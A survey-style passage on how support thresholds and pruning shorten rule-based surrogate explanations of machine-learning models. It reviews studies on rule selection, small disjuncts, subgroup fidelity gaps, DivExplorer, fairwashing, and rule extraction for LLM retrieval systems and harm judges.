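The forest yields far too many rules, so a second stage selects from them. It repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered, and stops when no remaining rule would add at least 0.5% of the cases that all the candidate rules together can cover. Yuan and colleagues introduced this cutoff because the last steps would otherwise add many rules that each cover very few new cases.

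The tests covered ten datasets, with minimum supports of 10 to 50 cases, minimum confidences of 70% to 90%, two to five bins per feature and a maximum of two to five conditions per rule. Each dataset was tested with all 400 combinations of these settings. The results for each value of a setting are averages over all combinations of the other settings.

The minimum support made little difference on most of the datasets. Yuan and colleagues explain that the rules on the simpler datasets easily cover more than 50 cases. But on the larger datasets, the 0.5% cutoff makes this result almost inevitable. The table shows the cutoff for five of the datasets, assuming the candidate rules can cover every case.

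| Dataset | Training cases | New cases a rule must add | Highest minimum support tested (50 cases), as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,545 | 63 | 0.4% |
| Dry bean | 10,888 | 55 | 0.5% |
| Loan | 6,317 | 32 | 0.8% |
| Obesity level | 1,688 | 9 | 3.0% |
| Music origin | 874 | 5 | 5.7% |

On the income data, a rule has to add 63 new cases to be selected, so raising the minimum support from 10 to 50 can hardly change the outcome. For the same reason, a user who lowers the minimum to 10 to see rare rules still won't see them. The sweep is more informative for the small datasets, where 50 cases is a high threshold. It shows that for simple problems with two outputs, a few broad rules can cover nearly everything.

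On the obesity data, which have seven classes, raising the minimum support by contrast removed many rules but reduced set coverage only slightly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the lost cases may be outliers that no rule with enough support can describe. However, they didn't examine those cases, and may be calling people outliers only because the threshold left them without a rule. The same result would appear if the model treated a small group of people consistently but differently from the rest.

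The minimum confidence had a much stronger effect. As it approached 90%, set coverage fell markedly on all ten datasets. A stricter minimum makes the program search further down each tree, where the rules are longer and cover fewer cases. This produced more rules on the two-class datasets, but on the harder datasets too few rules qualified, so the number of rules fell along with the coverage. The shortened list leaves out cases for which no short rule matches the model 90% of the time.

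Each result is an average over the other settings, so the sweep doesn't show what happens when someone sets both thresholds high, as they might to get a short list. The bins also limit what a rule can describe. They hold roughly equal numbers of cases, so with three bins the narrowest condition on a continuous feature applies to about a third of the data, and no single condition can pick out the few patients with extremely high blood sugar.

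In a second experiment, Yuan and colleagues varied the maximum number of conditions per rule from one to ten and compared their method with a single decision tree. With two conditions per rule, their method often covered all the cases, whereas the single tree needed longer rules to match that coverage. Their method used more rules than the tree, but about 15 were enough on every dataset except obesity. Limiting rule length therefore reduces coverage only slightly if the program can choose from many trees.

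### What a cap on the number of rules removes

A cap on the number of rules can do more damage. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that builds global rules from explanations of single cases. The paper's comparison of this method with an older one also tests such a cap.

CFIRE first uses a separate program, called a local explainer, to weight each feature by how much it contributed to the model's output for each case in a sample. It ignores features with 1% or less of the total weight. Then, for each output class, it finds combinations of features that were important together in at least 1% of that class's cases. It draws the smallest possible box, which is a range of values for each feature, around the cases that share a combination. If cases with a different output fall inside the box, a decision tree splits it into smaller boxes. Finally, CFIRE selects a few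 boxes that together cover the class, and these become its rules. The step-by-step selection is much the same as that of Yuan and colleagues.

The 1% threshold is less strict than most minimum supports. It applies to each class separately, so rules for a rare class aren't dropped just because the class is rare. It also counts combinations of features rather than values, so an applicant with a very unusual income still counts towards "income and age" like everybody else. The samples contained only 36 to 1,975 cases, so on most datasets 1% of a class is one or two cases.

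The older method, Anchors, builds a rule for one case at a time by adding conditions until the model gives the same output for at least 90% of similar cases. To explain the whole model, one then selects the most precise rules, each of which must cover at least one new case. Müller and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets and limited Anchors to the number of rules CFIRE had used. They called a result complete if it had at least one rule for every output class and was more precise than chance.

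CFIRE failed this test for 13 of the 700 networks, and Anchors failed it for 564. Without the cap, Anchors failed for 65 networks, including 50 from a single dataset, but needed 2.2 times as many rules on average. The table shows three of the datasets. F1 combines precision (how often the rules match the model where they apply) with recall (the share of the model's outputs that they reproduce), and a perfect score is 1.

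| Dataset | Method | Average number of rules | F1 | Networks with complete rules, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (3 classes) | CFIRE | 4.6 | 0.87 | 50 |
| | Anchors, capped | 4.6 | 0.72 | 0 |
| | Anchors, uncapped | 9.1 | 0.92 | 50 |
| Home-equity credit (2 classes) | CFIRE | 14.0 | 0.86 | 50 |
| | Anchors, capped | 14.0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| | Anchors, uncapped | 68.5 | 0.89 | 50 |
| Dry bean (7 classes) | CFIRE | 34.5 | 0.91 | 50 |
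| | Anchors, capped | 34.5 | 0.80 | 1 |
| | Anchors, uncapped | 64.0 | 0.87 | 50 |

In the credit test, the capped rules had an average precision of 0.80, well above chance, so they must have failed because a class was missing. There are only two classes, so a reader got about 14 fairly accurate rules for one verdict and none for the other. Neither verdict is rare, but the cap removed every rule for one of them because the selection ranked rules by precision and didn't reserve places for each class.

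Müller and colleagues ran the competing method themselves, and a better way of selecting Anchors rules might have worked within the cap. CFIRE's results support this, since it worked with the same number of rules by building its explanation class by class. Counting missing classes is also a better check than average precision, although it wouldn't reveal a missing subgroup within a class.

### Pruning rules that decide few cases

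CFIRE is designed to cover every case in its sample, so it tends to keep rules that matter for very few of them. Its rules can also contradict each other. One list in the 2025 paper predicts whether people will give blood. Its first rule predicts "no" for anyone who has given between 250 and 4,250 cubic centimetres in total. The second predicts "yes" for people who last gave one to four months ago and have given between 1,250 and 8,500 cubic centimetres. Both rules apply to somebody who last gave three months ago and has given 2,000 cubic centimetres in total. CFIRE then uses whichever rule was more accurate on the sample, but the reader sees both.

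Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, found that such conflicts are common. With one local explainer, 79% of the test cases in the credit data matched rules for both verdicts. Their remedy is to delete rules that rarely decide anything:

1. Calculate each rule's accuracy on the sample, using the model's outputs as the correct labels.
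2. For each case, find all the rules that apply and give one "win" to the most accurate of them.
3. Delete the rules with no wins, then those with one win, then two, and so on.
4. Stop before the accuracy of the whole set falls by more than a chosen tolerance, and keep the last version that stayed within it.

In a list that puts the most accurate rules first, a rule's support is its number of wins divided by the number of cases. The procedure therefore applies a minimum support threshold that depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to lose. With a tolerance of zero, it deletes only rules with no wins, so no prediction on the sample changes.

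In an invented example, six rules decide 600, 325, 60, 12, 3 and 0 of 1,000 cases, and together they match the model on 900. A tolerance of 5% allows that number to fall to 855. Deleting the three smallest rules costs at most 15 matches, leaving at least 885. If deleting the next rule would cost 50 more, the program stops and returns three rules. All of the new errors fall on the 15 cases that the deleted rules had decided, although the tolerance looks like a small loss spread evenly over all cases.

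Müller and colleagues applied the procedure to 2,100 rule models, made by explaining a similar collection of 700 networks with three local explainers. The table gives the average change relative to the unpruned rules. "Ambiguity" is the share of cases that match rules for more than one class.

| Tolerance | Measure | KernelSHAP | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Number of rules | −15.5% | −7.6% | −4.6% |
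| | Ambiguity | −20.6% | −9.0% | −5.4% |
| | F1 on test cases | −0.01% | −0.01% | +0.05% |
| 5% | Number of rules | −45.4% | −36.6% | −31.1% |
| | Ambiguity | −47.0% | −31.7% | −32.3% |
| | F1 on the sample | −1.5% | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| | F1 on test cases | −0.04% | −0.06% | −0.09% |

The results varied widely between datasets. Those for very small datasets such as iris and wine hardly changed, and on one dataset 30% to 50% of the cases remained ambiguous. Still, on average, a third to nearly half of the rules could be removed with almost no effect on new cases.

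This is good evidence that many rarely used rules are unnecessary. F1 fell by about 1.5% on the sample but by less than 0.1% on new cases, which suggests that some of the deleted rules had only fitted quirks of the sample. But the test sets were also small. The blood-donation sample has 150 people, and a rule that decided the prediction for one of them would do so for only about one person in a test set of similar size, which is too few to tell whether the rule described something real.

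Müller and colleagues don't describe the deleted rules or say whether any class lost all its rules. The procedure doesn't prevent this, and they don't report post-pruning results for the completeness check from the 2025 paper, which would reveal it.

### Rules for language-model systems

The methods described so far explain models for tabular data. Two groups have extracted rules from systems built on large language models, but neither used a minimum support threshold to shorten its rule list.

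*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to explain systems that search for documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question. Some rules state which documents lead to a certain kind of answer when present, for example "if document 2 is present, the system recommends an ineffective treatment". Other rules concern absent documents.

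The method checks every possible selection of the retrieved documents instead of counting how often a situation occurs. Three documents allow eight selections, four of which include document 2. The rule that the system recommends an ineffective treatment whenever document 2 is present is valid only if it holds in all four. Each selection counts once, so support is not used, and the required confidence is 100%.

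The search resembles Apriori but discards rules for being false instead of rare. It starts with all the documents and removes them step by step. If a selection makes the system give a different kind of answer, it is a counterexample to any rule whose documents it contains, so the program can skip all the smaller selections within it. Ten documents have 1,024 possible selections, and the program needed about 500 queries to find the rules about present documents and about 250 to find those about absent ones.

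This guarantees that a rule holds for every selection, as long as the model answers consistently. But a single deviating answer discards the rule. With five documents, a rule about one of them has to hold in 16 selections. If the model gave a deviating answer 1% of the time, the rule would be kept in 85% of searches. With ten documents, it has to hold in 512 selections and would be kept in only 0.6% of searches. A strict confidence requirement can therefore hide a rule that is true in nearly every case. Taking the majority of several answers reduces the problem, and Rorseth and colleagues tested this with up to ten answers per selection.

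Rorseth and colleagues used 50 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions each require two documents, and added three irrelevant documents to each. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They worked out from the design of the questions which rules the program should find. The program found nearly all the expected rules about documents whose presence leads to a correct answer, but it also found many unexpected ones. Nearly all the rules it found about absent documents were expected, but it missed many others that it should have found. The number of answers per selection made almost no difference.

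The benchmark counts unexpected rules as errors, but many of them accurately describe the system. The models often answered correctly without the necessary documents, using either what they had learned in training or clues in the supposedly irrelevant documents. For example, one question is whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first. The document on The Shins gives 1996 as the year they formed, so any document that dates a Beastie Boys song to before 1996 can replace the one on the Beastie Boys. Someone checking whether a system relies on its sources would want to see these rules.

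*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that explains how a language model judges whether a text is harmful. For each verdict, a second language model suggests reasons for and against it. The program keeps only the reasons supported by the words that influenced the verdict. In one example, the judging model wrongly flags a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. The explanation gives "cutting off heads" as a reason for the verdict and "culinary context" as a reason against it.

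Their method, GloVE, then shortens the collection by merging similar reasons under a common label, so a rare reason can remain as part of a broader one. A separate program checks that the reasons imply the new label. The table compares GloVE's fidelity for two judges with that of GELPE, an older method that builds a decision tree from influential words. The F1 scores in brackets presumably measure agreement on "harmful" verdicts.

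| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% (0.93) | 61% (0.75) | 93% (0.96) | 97% (0.98) |
| BeaverTails | 71% (0.69) | 71% (0.69) | 73% (0.70) | 73% (0.16) |
| HarmBench | 98% (1.00) | 34% (0.15) | 97% (0.98) | 99% (0.99) |
| OpenAIMod | 83% (0.85) | 71% (0.69) | 57% (0.67) | 68% (0.28) |
| SafeRLHF | 84% (0.87) | 56% (0.65) | 70% (0.73) | 61% (0.75) |
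| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% (0.99) | 22% (0.35) | 97% (0.99) | 99% (0.99) |
| XSTest | 74% (0.81) | 52% (0.52) | 60% (0.66) | 63% (0.08) |

The highest figures, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative because both datasets consist of harmful requests. If a judge flags nearly all of them, a single default rule that labels everything harmful would also score close to 100%. The mixed datasets are a harder test. On BeaverTails, both methods match LlamaGuard's verdict 73% of the time, but GELPE's F1 is only 0.16, so its rules and the judge rarely label the same text harmful.

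Gajcin and colleagues' experiment without the check on merged labels is an even clearer example. For LlamaGuard on OpenAIMod, removing the check raised fidelity, the usual measure, from 56% to 73%, but F1 fell from 0.60 to zero. The explanation had stopped reproducing the judge's harmful verdicts. Removing the check can also lower fidelity, which fell from 77% to 32% for the same judge on SafeRLHF. Merging avoids a cutoff for rare reasons, but it can still lose them if the merged labels aren't checked.

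### Thresholds in practice

Designers choose very different thresholds, and the same percentage can mean different things depending on what it refers to.

| Method or study | Threshold | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| *sbrl*, the R package | 10% support | Default for mining candidate conditions |
| *Interpretable Machine Learning Classifiers for Brain Tumour Survival Prediction* | 10% support, 80% confidence | 102 of 1,018 patients |
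| RuleMatrix, diabetes example by Ming and colleagues | 2% support | Collapses rules that cover at most 11 of 576 training patients |
| CFIRE, by Müller and colleagues | 1% of a class | Applies to combinations of important features |
| Hierarchical Surrogate Rules, by Yuan and colleagues | 0.5% | Counts only cases that no selected rule covers yet |

The brain-tumour study fitted its rules to patients' survival, not to another model's outputs, but it shows how a 10% threshold can exclude diagnoses from a rule list. The final dataset has nine diagnoses, of which malignant glioma accounts for 46.5% of patients, metastasis for 19.0% and benign meningioma for 13.6%. If the threshold applies to all patients, no rule can mention any of the other six, which include lymphoma and malignant meningioma and together affect about 21% of patients. If it applies to each survival group separately, one or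 two of the six might reach it.

Some rare diagnoses had disappeared even earlier. The raw data contained more than 30 tumour types, and the researchers combined those with fewer than ten patients into a "rare tumour" category. They also reduced 37 types of symptom to six groups. Grouping is reasonable for predicting survival with so few patients, but lowering the support threshold later to look for unusual cases can't recover the lost distinctions.

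*PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) lets users influence which rules they see, but it still applies a minimum support. The user ranks a few rules that explain a decision, and the method infers what the user values and ranks the remaining rules accordingly. It mines the candidates with Apriori, so a rule below the minimum support never reaches the user. Support also enters the score with a weight that can't be negative. The weight can be zero for a user who doesn't care about support, but the method can't represent a user who prefers rules because they are rare.

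## Measurements of what short rule lists leave out

Studies in neighbouring fields are more relevant to the deleted rules than the benchmarks are, because they count errors separately for rare cases, demographic groups or subgroups identified by a program. None of the studies below applied a minimum support threshold to a surrogate's rules and then inspected the rules it removed, so their findings apply to support filters only by inference.

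### Errors gather in small rules

The oldest evidence concerns rules learned from real outcomes. A "disjunct" is one of the alternative descriptions that together define a class, such as a rule or a leaf of a decision tree. It is small if it correctly classifies few training cases. Holte, Acker and Porter (1989), in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, reported that many small disjuncts misclassify new cases at a high rate. Learning programs of the time selected the most general condition that fitted the data, which works well when hundreds of cases support a rule. But many conditions fit three cases equally well, and the most general of these also covers new cases that have little in common with the three.

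Holte and colleagues found it difficult to delete the unreliable rules without harming the others. They also tried favoring more specific conditions in small disjuncts, which helped only partly.

Weiss and Hirsh (2000) used 30 datasets in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts*, whereas earlier studies had each covered one or two, such as records of telephone faults. They grew decision trees with C4.5, a standard program, splitting the data until each leaf held training cases of a single class. They counted how many new cases each leaf classified correctly and incorrectly, averaging over ten divisions of the data.

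One dataset holds the voting records of 435 members of the US House of Representatives, and the task is to predict each member's party. The decision tree had about 50 leaves, 45 of which had fewer than ten training cases. Leaves with at most four training cases accounted for 5% of the correct predictions but 73% of the errors. The tree misclassified 6.9% of new cases overall, so these leaves must have covered about 10% of those cases and been wrong about half the time, while the other leaves were wrong about 2% of the time.

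To compare datasets, Weiss and Hirsh go through the leaves from smallest to largest and plot the share of errors covered so far against the share of correct predictions. Their measure, error concentration, is the area between this curve and the diagonal, as a percentage of the largest possible area. It is 0 if the errors are spread evenly and 100 if the smallest leaves contain them all. Error concentration is 84.8 for the voting data and averages 47.1 over the 30 datasets.

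For five other datasets, the table covers the smallest leaves that together account for 10% of the correct predictions. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Overall error rate | Share of all errors in the smallest leaves | Error rate of the smallest leaves | Error rate of the other leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgames | 0.3% | 75% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Breast cancer | 5.0% | 47% | 20% | 3% |
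| Adult census | 16.3% | 29% | 36% | 13% |
| German credit | 31.7% | 18% | 45% | 30% |
| Market2 (from AT&T) | 46.3% | 10% | 47% | 46% |

A tree's errors are mostly in small leaves when the tree is accurate overall, but they are spread across leaves of all sizes when the problem is hard. The breast-cancer row has 699 specimens, the same number as the dataset in the scenario with Mary, the medical student. In that row, the smallest leaves cover about 12% of the specimens and contain almost half of the errors. Mary's model was a neural network, not this tree, but the result gives some reason to suspect the seven rules she never opened.

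Weiss and Hirsh also tested pruning, which removes a tree's less useful branches. On the voting data, it reduced the number of leaves with fewer than ten cases from 45 to 7, and the error rate fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. Over all 30 datasets, the average error rate fell only from 18.4% to 17.5%. If the smallest leaves, covering 10% of the training cases, had been as accurate as the rest, the average would have been 15.2%, so pruning achieved less than a third of that reduction. It also made the larger leaves less precise, because they now also classified the cases from the deleted leaves. On the datasets with the lowest error concentration, pruning raised the error rate.

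In all of these errors, the tree predicts the wrong party for a member. A surrogate's rule, by contrast, counts as correct if it matches the model's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

Suppose somebody wants an explanation of the unpruned voting tree itself. Each leaf is then a rule with 100% confidence, since it reproduces the tree exactly. A minimum support of five training cases, or about 1.3%, would hide the tiny leaves. The displayed rules would still cover 90% of the members, and the model would be right about 98% of those. But 73% of the model's mistakes would be in the hidden part. Weiss and Hirsh didn't run this test, and pruning isn't a support filter, but their counts show how many of a model's errors can fall under its rarest rules.

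The reasons small rules fail also apply less to a surrogate. *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* (Weiss, 1995) lists wrong class labels, errors in the features, missing features and small training sets. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the surrogate's labels contain no noise, and new queries can supply more labels. No features are missing unless the designer dropped some or binned them coarsely. So a small rule in a well-sampled surrogate should describe the model far more reliably than a small rule learned from records describes the world.

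Support also does not show whether a rule is needed, since a rule with few cases may be impossible to replace and one with thousands may be redundant. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives an exact test of redundancy for unordered rule sets, and the test does not use support. A rule is redundant if every possible input that meets its condition also meets the condition of another rule with the same label. A logic solver can check this while accounting for constraints on the inputs, such as that nobody without a job has a salary. If no two rules with different labels ever apply to the same input, deleting a redundant rule changes no prediction for any valid input. Müller and colleagues' pruning at zero tolerance guarantees this only for the cases in the sample.

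### Fidelity for different groups

Small disjuncts show where a model fails, while *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines where surrogates fail to match the model. It measures fidelity separately for groups defined by sex or race, using data on income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. None of the models or surrogates had the group label as an input.

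The researchers trained a neural network and a logistic regression (a formula that adds up weighted features) on half of each dataset. They fitted the surrogates to the models' outputs on another 30% and measured fidelity on a final 10%. Two of the four explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, explain single decisions. The other two, a sum of smooth curves (one per feature) and a small decision tree, explain the model as a whole. The decision tree is the closest of the four to a rule list.

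One of their measures is the largest shortfall from the average,

shortfall = highest value, over all groups, of (overall fidelity − fidelity within the group).

The other is the average difference between two groups. The table gives both, in percentage points, for the decision tree used as a surrogate for the neural network.

| Dataset | Groups | Largest shortfall | Average difference between groups |
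|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 2, by sex | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Law students | 5, by race | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 2, by sex | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Recidivism | 2, by race | 0.9 | 2.3 |

Three of the four shortfalls are small, but on the law student data, overall fidelity is more than 11 points higher than fidelity for one group. LIME's shortfall on the same data is larger, at 21.4 points.

The group with the worst explanations isn't always a minority. In the census data it was men, the larger group. With two groups, the shortfall divided by the difference in fidelity between the groups gives the better-explained group's share of the data, which here is 1.1/3.4, or about a third. Rarity is therefore only one cause of poor fidelity, and lowering a support threshold wouldn't remove the others.

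The size of the gap between groups also depends on the measure. The logistic regression predicted survival for 96% of the intensive-care patients, so the tree's failures on the other 4% have little effect on its overall agreement with the regression. That agreement differed by only 1.2 points between men and women. The difference was 8.1 points on a measure that gives more weight to the rare predictions of death, the probability that the tree gives a higher risk score to a patient the regression predicted would die than to one it predicted would survive.

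Balagopalan and colleagues tried several remedies:

- For the decision trees, they duplicated cases from smaller groups until all groups were equal in size. This didn't help on most datasets, and with one model for the intensive-care data the gap grew substantially.
- For LIME, they first fitted an explanation, then gave extra weight to the cases it got wrong and fitted it again. The gaps shrank on three of the four datasets when the model was a neural network, but differences of 1 to 2 points remained.
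- They also retrained the neural networks to treat the groups more equally. For law students, the tree's average difference between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. On the measure that weights rare predictions, however, it rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

The last remedy changes the model instead of the explanation, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use. The failure of simple duplication is more surprising. Duplication gives a small group more weight but adds no new information about how the model treats that group. New queries to the model would add that information, but Balagopalan and colleagues didn't test them.

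The experiment limited the number of features in an explanation, which was the closest it came to shortening, but it didn't filter rules by support. For LIME and SHAP, gaps were larger when explanations used fewer features, while for the global methods the gap varied without a steady trend. It's plausible that deleting low-support rules would also widen the gaps, at least when a group is small and the model treats it differently, but the experiment didn't test this.

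### Searching for unusual subgroups

Balagopalan and colleagues had to decide in advance which groups to compare. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Looking for Trouble*, describe DivExplorer, a program that searches for the groups itself. It combines feature values into subgroups, such as "over 45 and white", and compares each subgroup with the whole dataset:

divergence = rate in the subgroup − rate in the whole dataset.

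The rate can be any share of cases, such as the false-positive rate. For COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, a false positive is someone rated high risk who isn't charged again within two years. In Pastor and colleagues' data on 6,172 defendants, 8.8% of those who didn't reoffend were false positives. The rate was 15.0% among African-American men and 26.7% among those with more than three earlier offences. Among those who were also aged 25 to 45, who make up 13% of the defendants, it was 30.8%.

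DivExplorer reports every subgroup above a minimum support, which was 10% in this example. Lowering this threshold can only add subgroups to the results. Slice Finder, an earlier program, stops refining a subgroup once it finds a large enough problem, so it can miss a worse problem within that subgroup. The rule search of Yuan and colleagues has the same weakness.

Dividing a subgroup can't lower the highest divergence either. A subgroup's rate is a weighted average of the rates in its parts, so at least one part must be at least as far from the overall rate as the subgroup is. For example, when Pastor and colleagues divided "more than three earlier offences" into "four to seven" and "more than seven", the second part had a higher divergence than the undivided group.

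They built an artificial dataset that shows how much a threshold can hide. It has 50,000 cases with ten features, each set to 0 or 1 at random. They trained a classifier to predict "yes" when the first three features, a, b and c, are equal, and "no" otherwise. They then changed the correct answer to "no" for half of the cases where these features are equal, so the classifier's "yes" is a false positive in those cases. The rates in the table are calculated from this design, assuming that the classifier learned its rule perfectly.

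| Minimum support | Most specific subgroups reported | Support of each | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | One feature, such as a = 1 | 50% | 14%, the same as overall |
| 20% | Two features, such as a = b = 1 | 25% | 33% |
| 10% | Three features, such as a = b = c = 1 | 12.5% | 100% |

With a support threshold of 30%, the program finds no problems. With a threshold of 10%, it finds two subgroups in which the classifier answers "yes" to every case whose correct answer is "no". Each subgroup contains about 6,250 cases, so the need to avoid chance findings doesn't justify the higher threshold. The 30% threshold hides the fault because it depends on a combination of features, and each additional feature halves the support.

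Pastor and colleagues justify the threshold much as Agrawal and colleagues did for shopping data: small subgroups produce unreliable rates, and common problems are likely to matter more. But DivExplorer also has a remedy for unreliable rates that doesn't depend on support. If a subgroup has k false positives and m correct negatives, the program estimates its rate as

(k + 1) / (k + m + 2).

This pulls the estimates for very small groups towards one half. The program also calculates a t-value, which is the difference between a group's estimate and the overall rate, divided by their combined uncertainty. In a single comparison, a t-value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

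Against the COMPAS overall rate of 8.8%, for example, 2 false positives among 5 people give a t-value of about 1.9, while 20 among 50 give about 4.7. The observed rate is 40% in both groups, but only the larger group provides convincing evidence. Fifty people are 0.8% of the COMPAS data, far below the 10% threshold, but a filter on the t-value would keep the group of 50 and drop the group of 5.

The t-value is calculated as if each subgroup were the only one examined. Among 1,000 subgroups with nothing unusual happening, about 50 would have t-values beyond 2 by chance. The most divergent COMPAS subgroups have t-values from 4.5 to 12.2, so they aren't in doubt. But anyone who lowers the support threshold to find rare problems should require a higher t-value or check the findings on new data.

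Wu reproduced the results with help from their authors, as described in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*. A follow-up, *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021), extends divergence from rates to averages, such as law students' grades, and uses a minimum support of 0.5%, a twentieth of the COMPAS threshold. *Divisi* (2025) introduces an interactive tool that finds subgroups with a faster, approximate search and lets users change how it ranks them.

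DivExplorer uses a support filter on subgroups of data, and its published COMPAS results compare a model with real outcomes. It could easily be applied to a surrogate because it accepts any yes-or-no outcome. If the outcome is "the surrogate and the model disagree", the program lists the subgroups in which fidelity is unusually low, without users having to name them first. Running it before and after a threshold shortens a rule list would show which subgroups had lost their explanation, if DivExplorer's own support threshold was low enough to include them.

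### Choosing the list that looks fair

Someone can also deliberately choose a rule list that leaves out unfair treatment. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a company can search for a short rule list that closely imitates an unfair model but looks much fairer, a practice they call fairwashing.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still understate a gap between groups, because someone can choose where its errors fall. Suppose a quarter of applicants are women, and a model approves 70% of men and 50% of women. A surrogate copies every decision, except that it also approves some of the women the model rejected, equal to 10% of all women. It therefore approves 60% of women, which halves the apparent gap from 20 points to 10. Only 2.5% of all applicants get a different decision, so fidelity is 97.5%.

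Balagopalan and colleagues prove the general relationship. Count an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0, and let e be the surrogate's output minus the model's, averaged over a group. Then

gap shown by the surrogate = gap in the model + e(group 1) − e(group 2).

Fidelity counts errors in both directions, but in e they can cancel out. So a surrogate can make many errors and still show the true gap, or make few and hide much of it.

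Aïvodji and colleagues built a program, LaundryML, to find such lists. It is a modified version of CORELS, and its score, which should be as low as possible, is

score = (1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λK.

As in CORELS, λ is the penalty per rule and K is the number of rules. Error is the share of cases where the list and the model disagree, unfairness is the gap between the groups' rates, and β sets the weight of that gap. The program produced 50 lists for each of 12 combinations of β and λ. From these, the researchers kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

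The models were random forests. On the census data, the model's gap between men and women was 13 points, while the chosen list showed a gap of 5.8 points and had a fidelity of 90.8%. On data about reoffending, the model's racial gap was 17 points and the list's was 8, but the list's fidelity was only 74.8%. The census result is more worrying because a reader who asked for the fidelity figure might well reject a list that disagrees with the model on a quarter of decisions, but would probably accept one that matches it on about 91%.

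Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the test with four datasets, four types of model and four definitions of unfairness. Their surrogates included rule lists and trees, but the main figures are for logistic regression. When surrogates showed at most half the unfairness of the original models, fidelity stayed above 92% on the census data, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit-card defaults and 81% on COMPAS. The credit-card models had gaps of only 1 to 4 points to begin with, so there was little unfairness to hide. The COMPAS models had the largest gaps, and hiding half of them reduced fidelity the most.

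Fidelity and unfairness were about the same on people the surrogate's makers hadn't seen, so testing it on new cases would not help an auditor expose it. Replacing the model did not reliably expose it either. In one census example, a surrogate made for a neural network matched that network 95% of the time and three other types of model 93% to 95% of the time.

Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that fidelity may be unusually low in particular subgroups. In the loan example, it would be 90% for women and 100% for men. But the law-school results show that honest surrogates have such differences too, and a careful fairwasher can avoid them by making the surrogate approve an extra 5% of the women and reject an extra 5% of the men. The apparent gap would again be 10 points, but fidelity would be 95% in both groups. An auditor with access to the model's decisions should therefore use those decisions,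 not the surrogate, to compare the groups' approval rates.

These experiments searched for fair-looking lists and didn't test a minimum support. A threshold works differently. It removes rules because they are small, whatever they describe, and may make a model look fairer or less fair than it is. LaundryML removes rules because of what they reveal. By the deletion argument for CORELS, a rule stays in the best list only if

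(1 − β) × (errors added by deleting it) + β × (unfairness added by deleting it) ≥ λ.

With β = 0.9 and λ = 0.005, a rule that has no effect on the gap must prevent errors on at least 5% of the cases. If deleting a rule would make the list look fairer, the second term is negative, and the rule must prevent even more errors to be kept. A rule that describes unfair treatment can therefore be dropped even if it covers a large share of the cases, whereas an ordinary support threshold would keep it.

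In practice, accidental and deliberate omissions are hard to tell apart, because the company chooses the threshold. A company that applies one threshold, fixed in advance, may drop an embarrassing rule by accident. If it tries twenty thresholds and publishes the list that looks fairest, it is doing by hand what LaundryML does automatically. A reader can't tell which happened from the published list alone, so an auditor needs the full list and a record of the thresholds the company tried.

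## Cases in which an unusual rule exposed a fault

A few published cases describe an unusual rule, the fault it exposed and what people did about it. They show what a reader can miss when a list is shortened, whereas error counts and fidelity gaps only indicate how much the list leaves out. The cases prove that such rules exist in realistic models and can matter, but they can't show how often, because researchers write up the rules that exposed a fault and rarely mention the hundreds that turned out to be harmless.

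### Credit-card approvals

The most detailed case comes from *RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a program for displaying the rules of models that combine many decision trees. The program takes the rules directly from the model rather than from a surrogate. It shows 80 rules at a time, including some chosen for a high anomaly score, and keeps the others available. The score measures how far a rule's prediction differs from what the other rules would lead one to expect for its conditions, not how rare the rule is.

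A bank account manager and a data scientist used the program to examine a random forest of 200 trees, trained on an Australian dataset of 690 credit-card applicants. The forest contained 7,085 rules and classified 83.6% of the test cases correctly.

Each applicant falls under exactly one rule in each of the 200 trees, so the 7,085 rules cover an average of 2.8% of applicants each. At most ten rules in a tree can each cover 10% or more of applicants, so a minimum support of 10% would keep at most 2,000 rules and remove at least 5,085, or about 72%.

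The manager began with the common rules and noticed one whose confidence was much lower than that of rules with similar coverage. Some of the applicants it covered had no job, income or credit score and had a record of defaults, yet the data listed them as approved. He looked up the other applicants with these features and found that most had been rejected, so he changed the odd labels to "rejected". After retraining, accuracy rose to 86.2%.

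He then sorted the rules by anomaly score. The top rule approved young, single, unemployed applicants with a medium to low income. It covered one person, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience. The manager decided the applicant should have been rejected and corrected the label.

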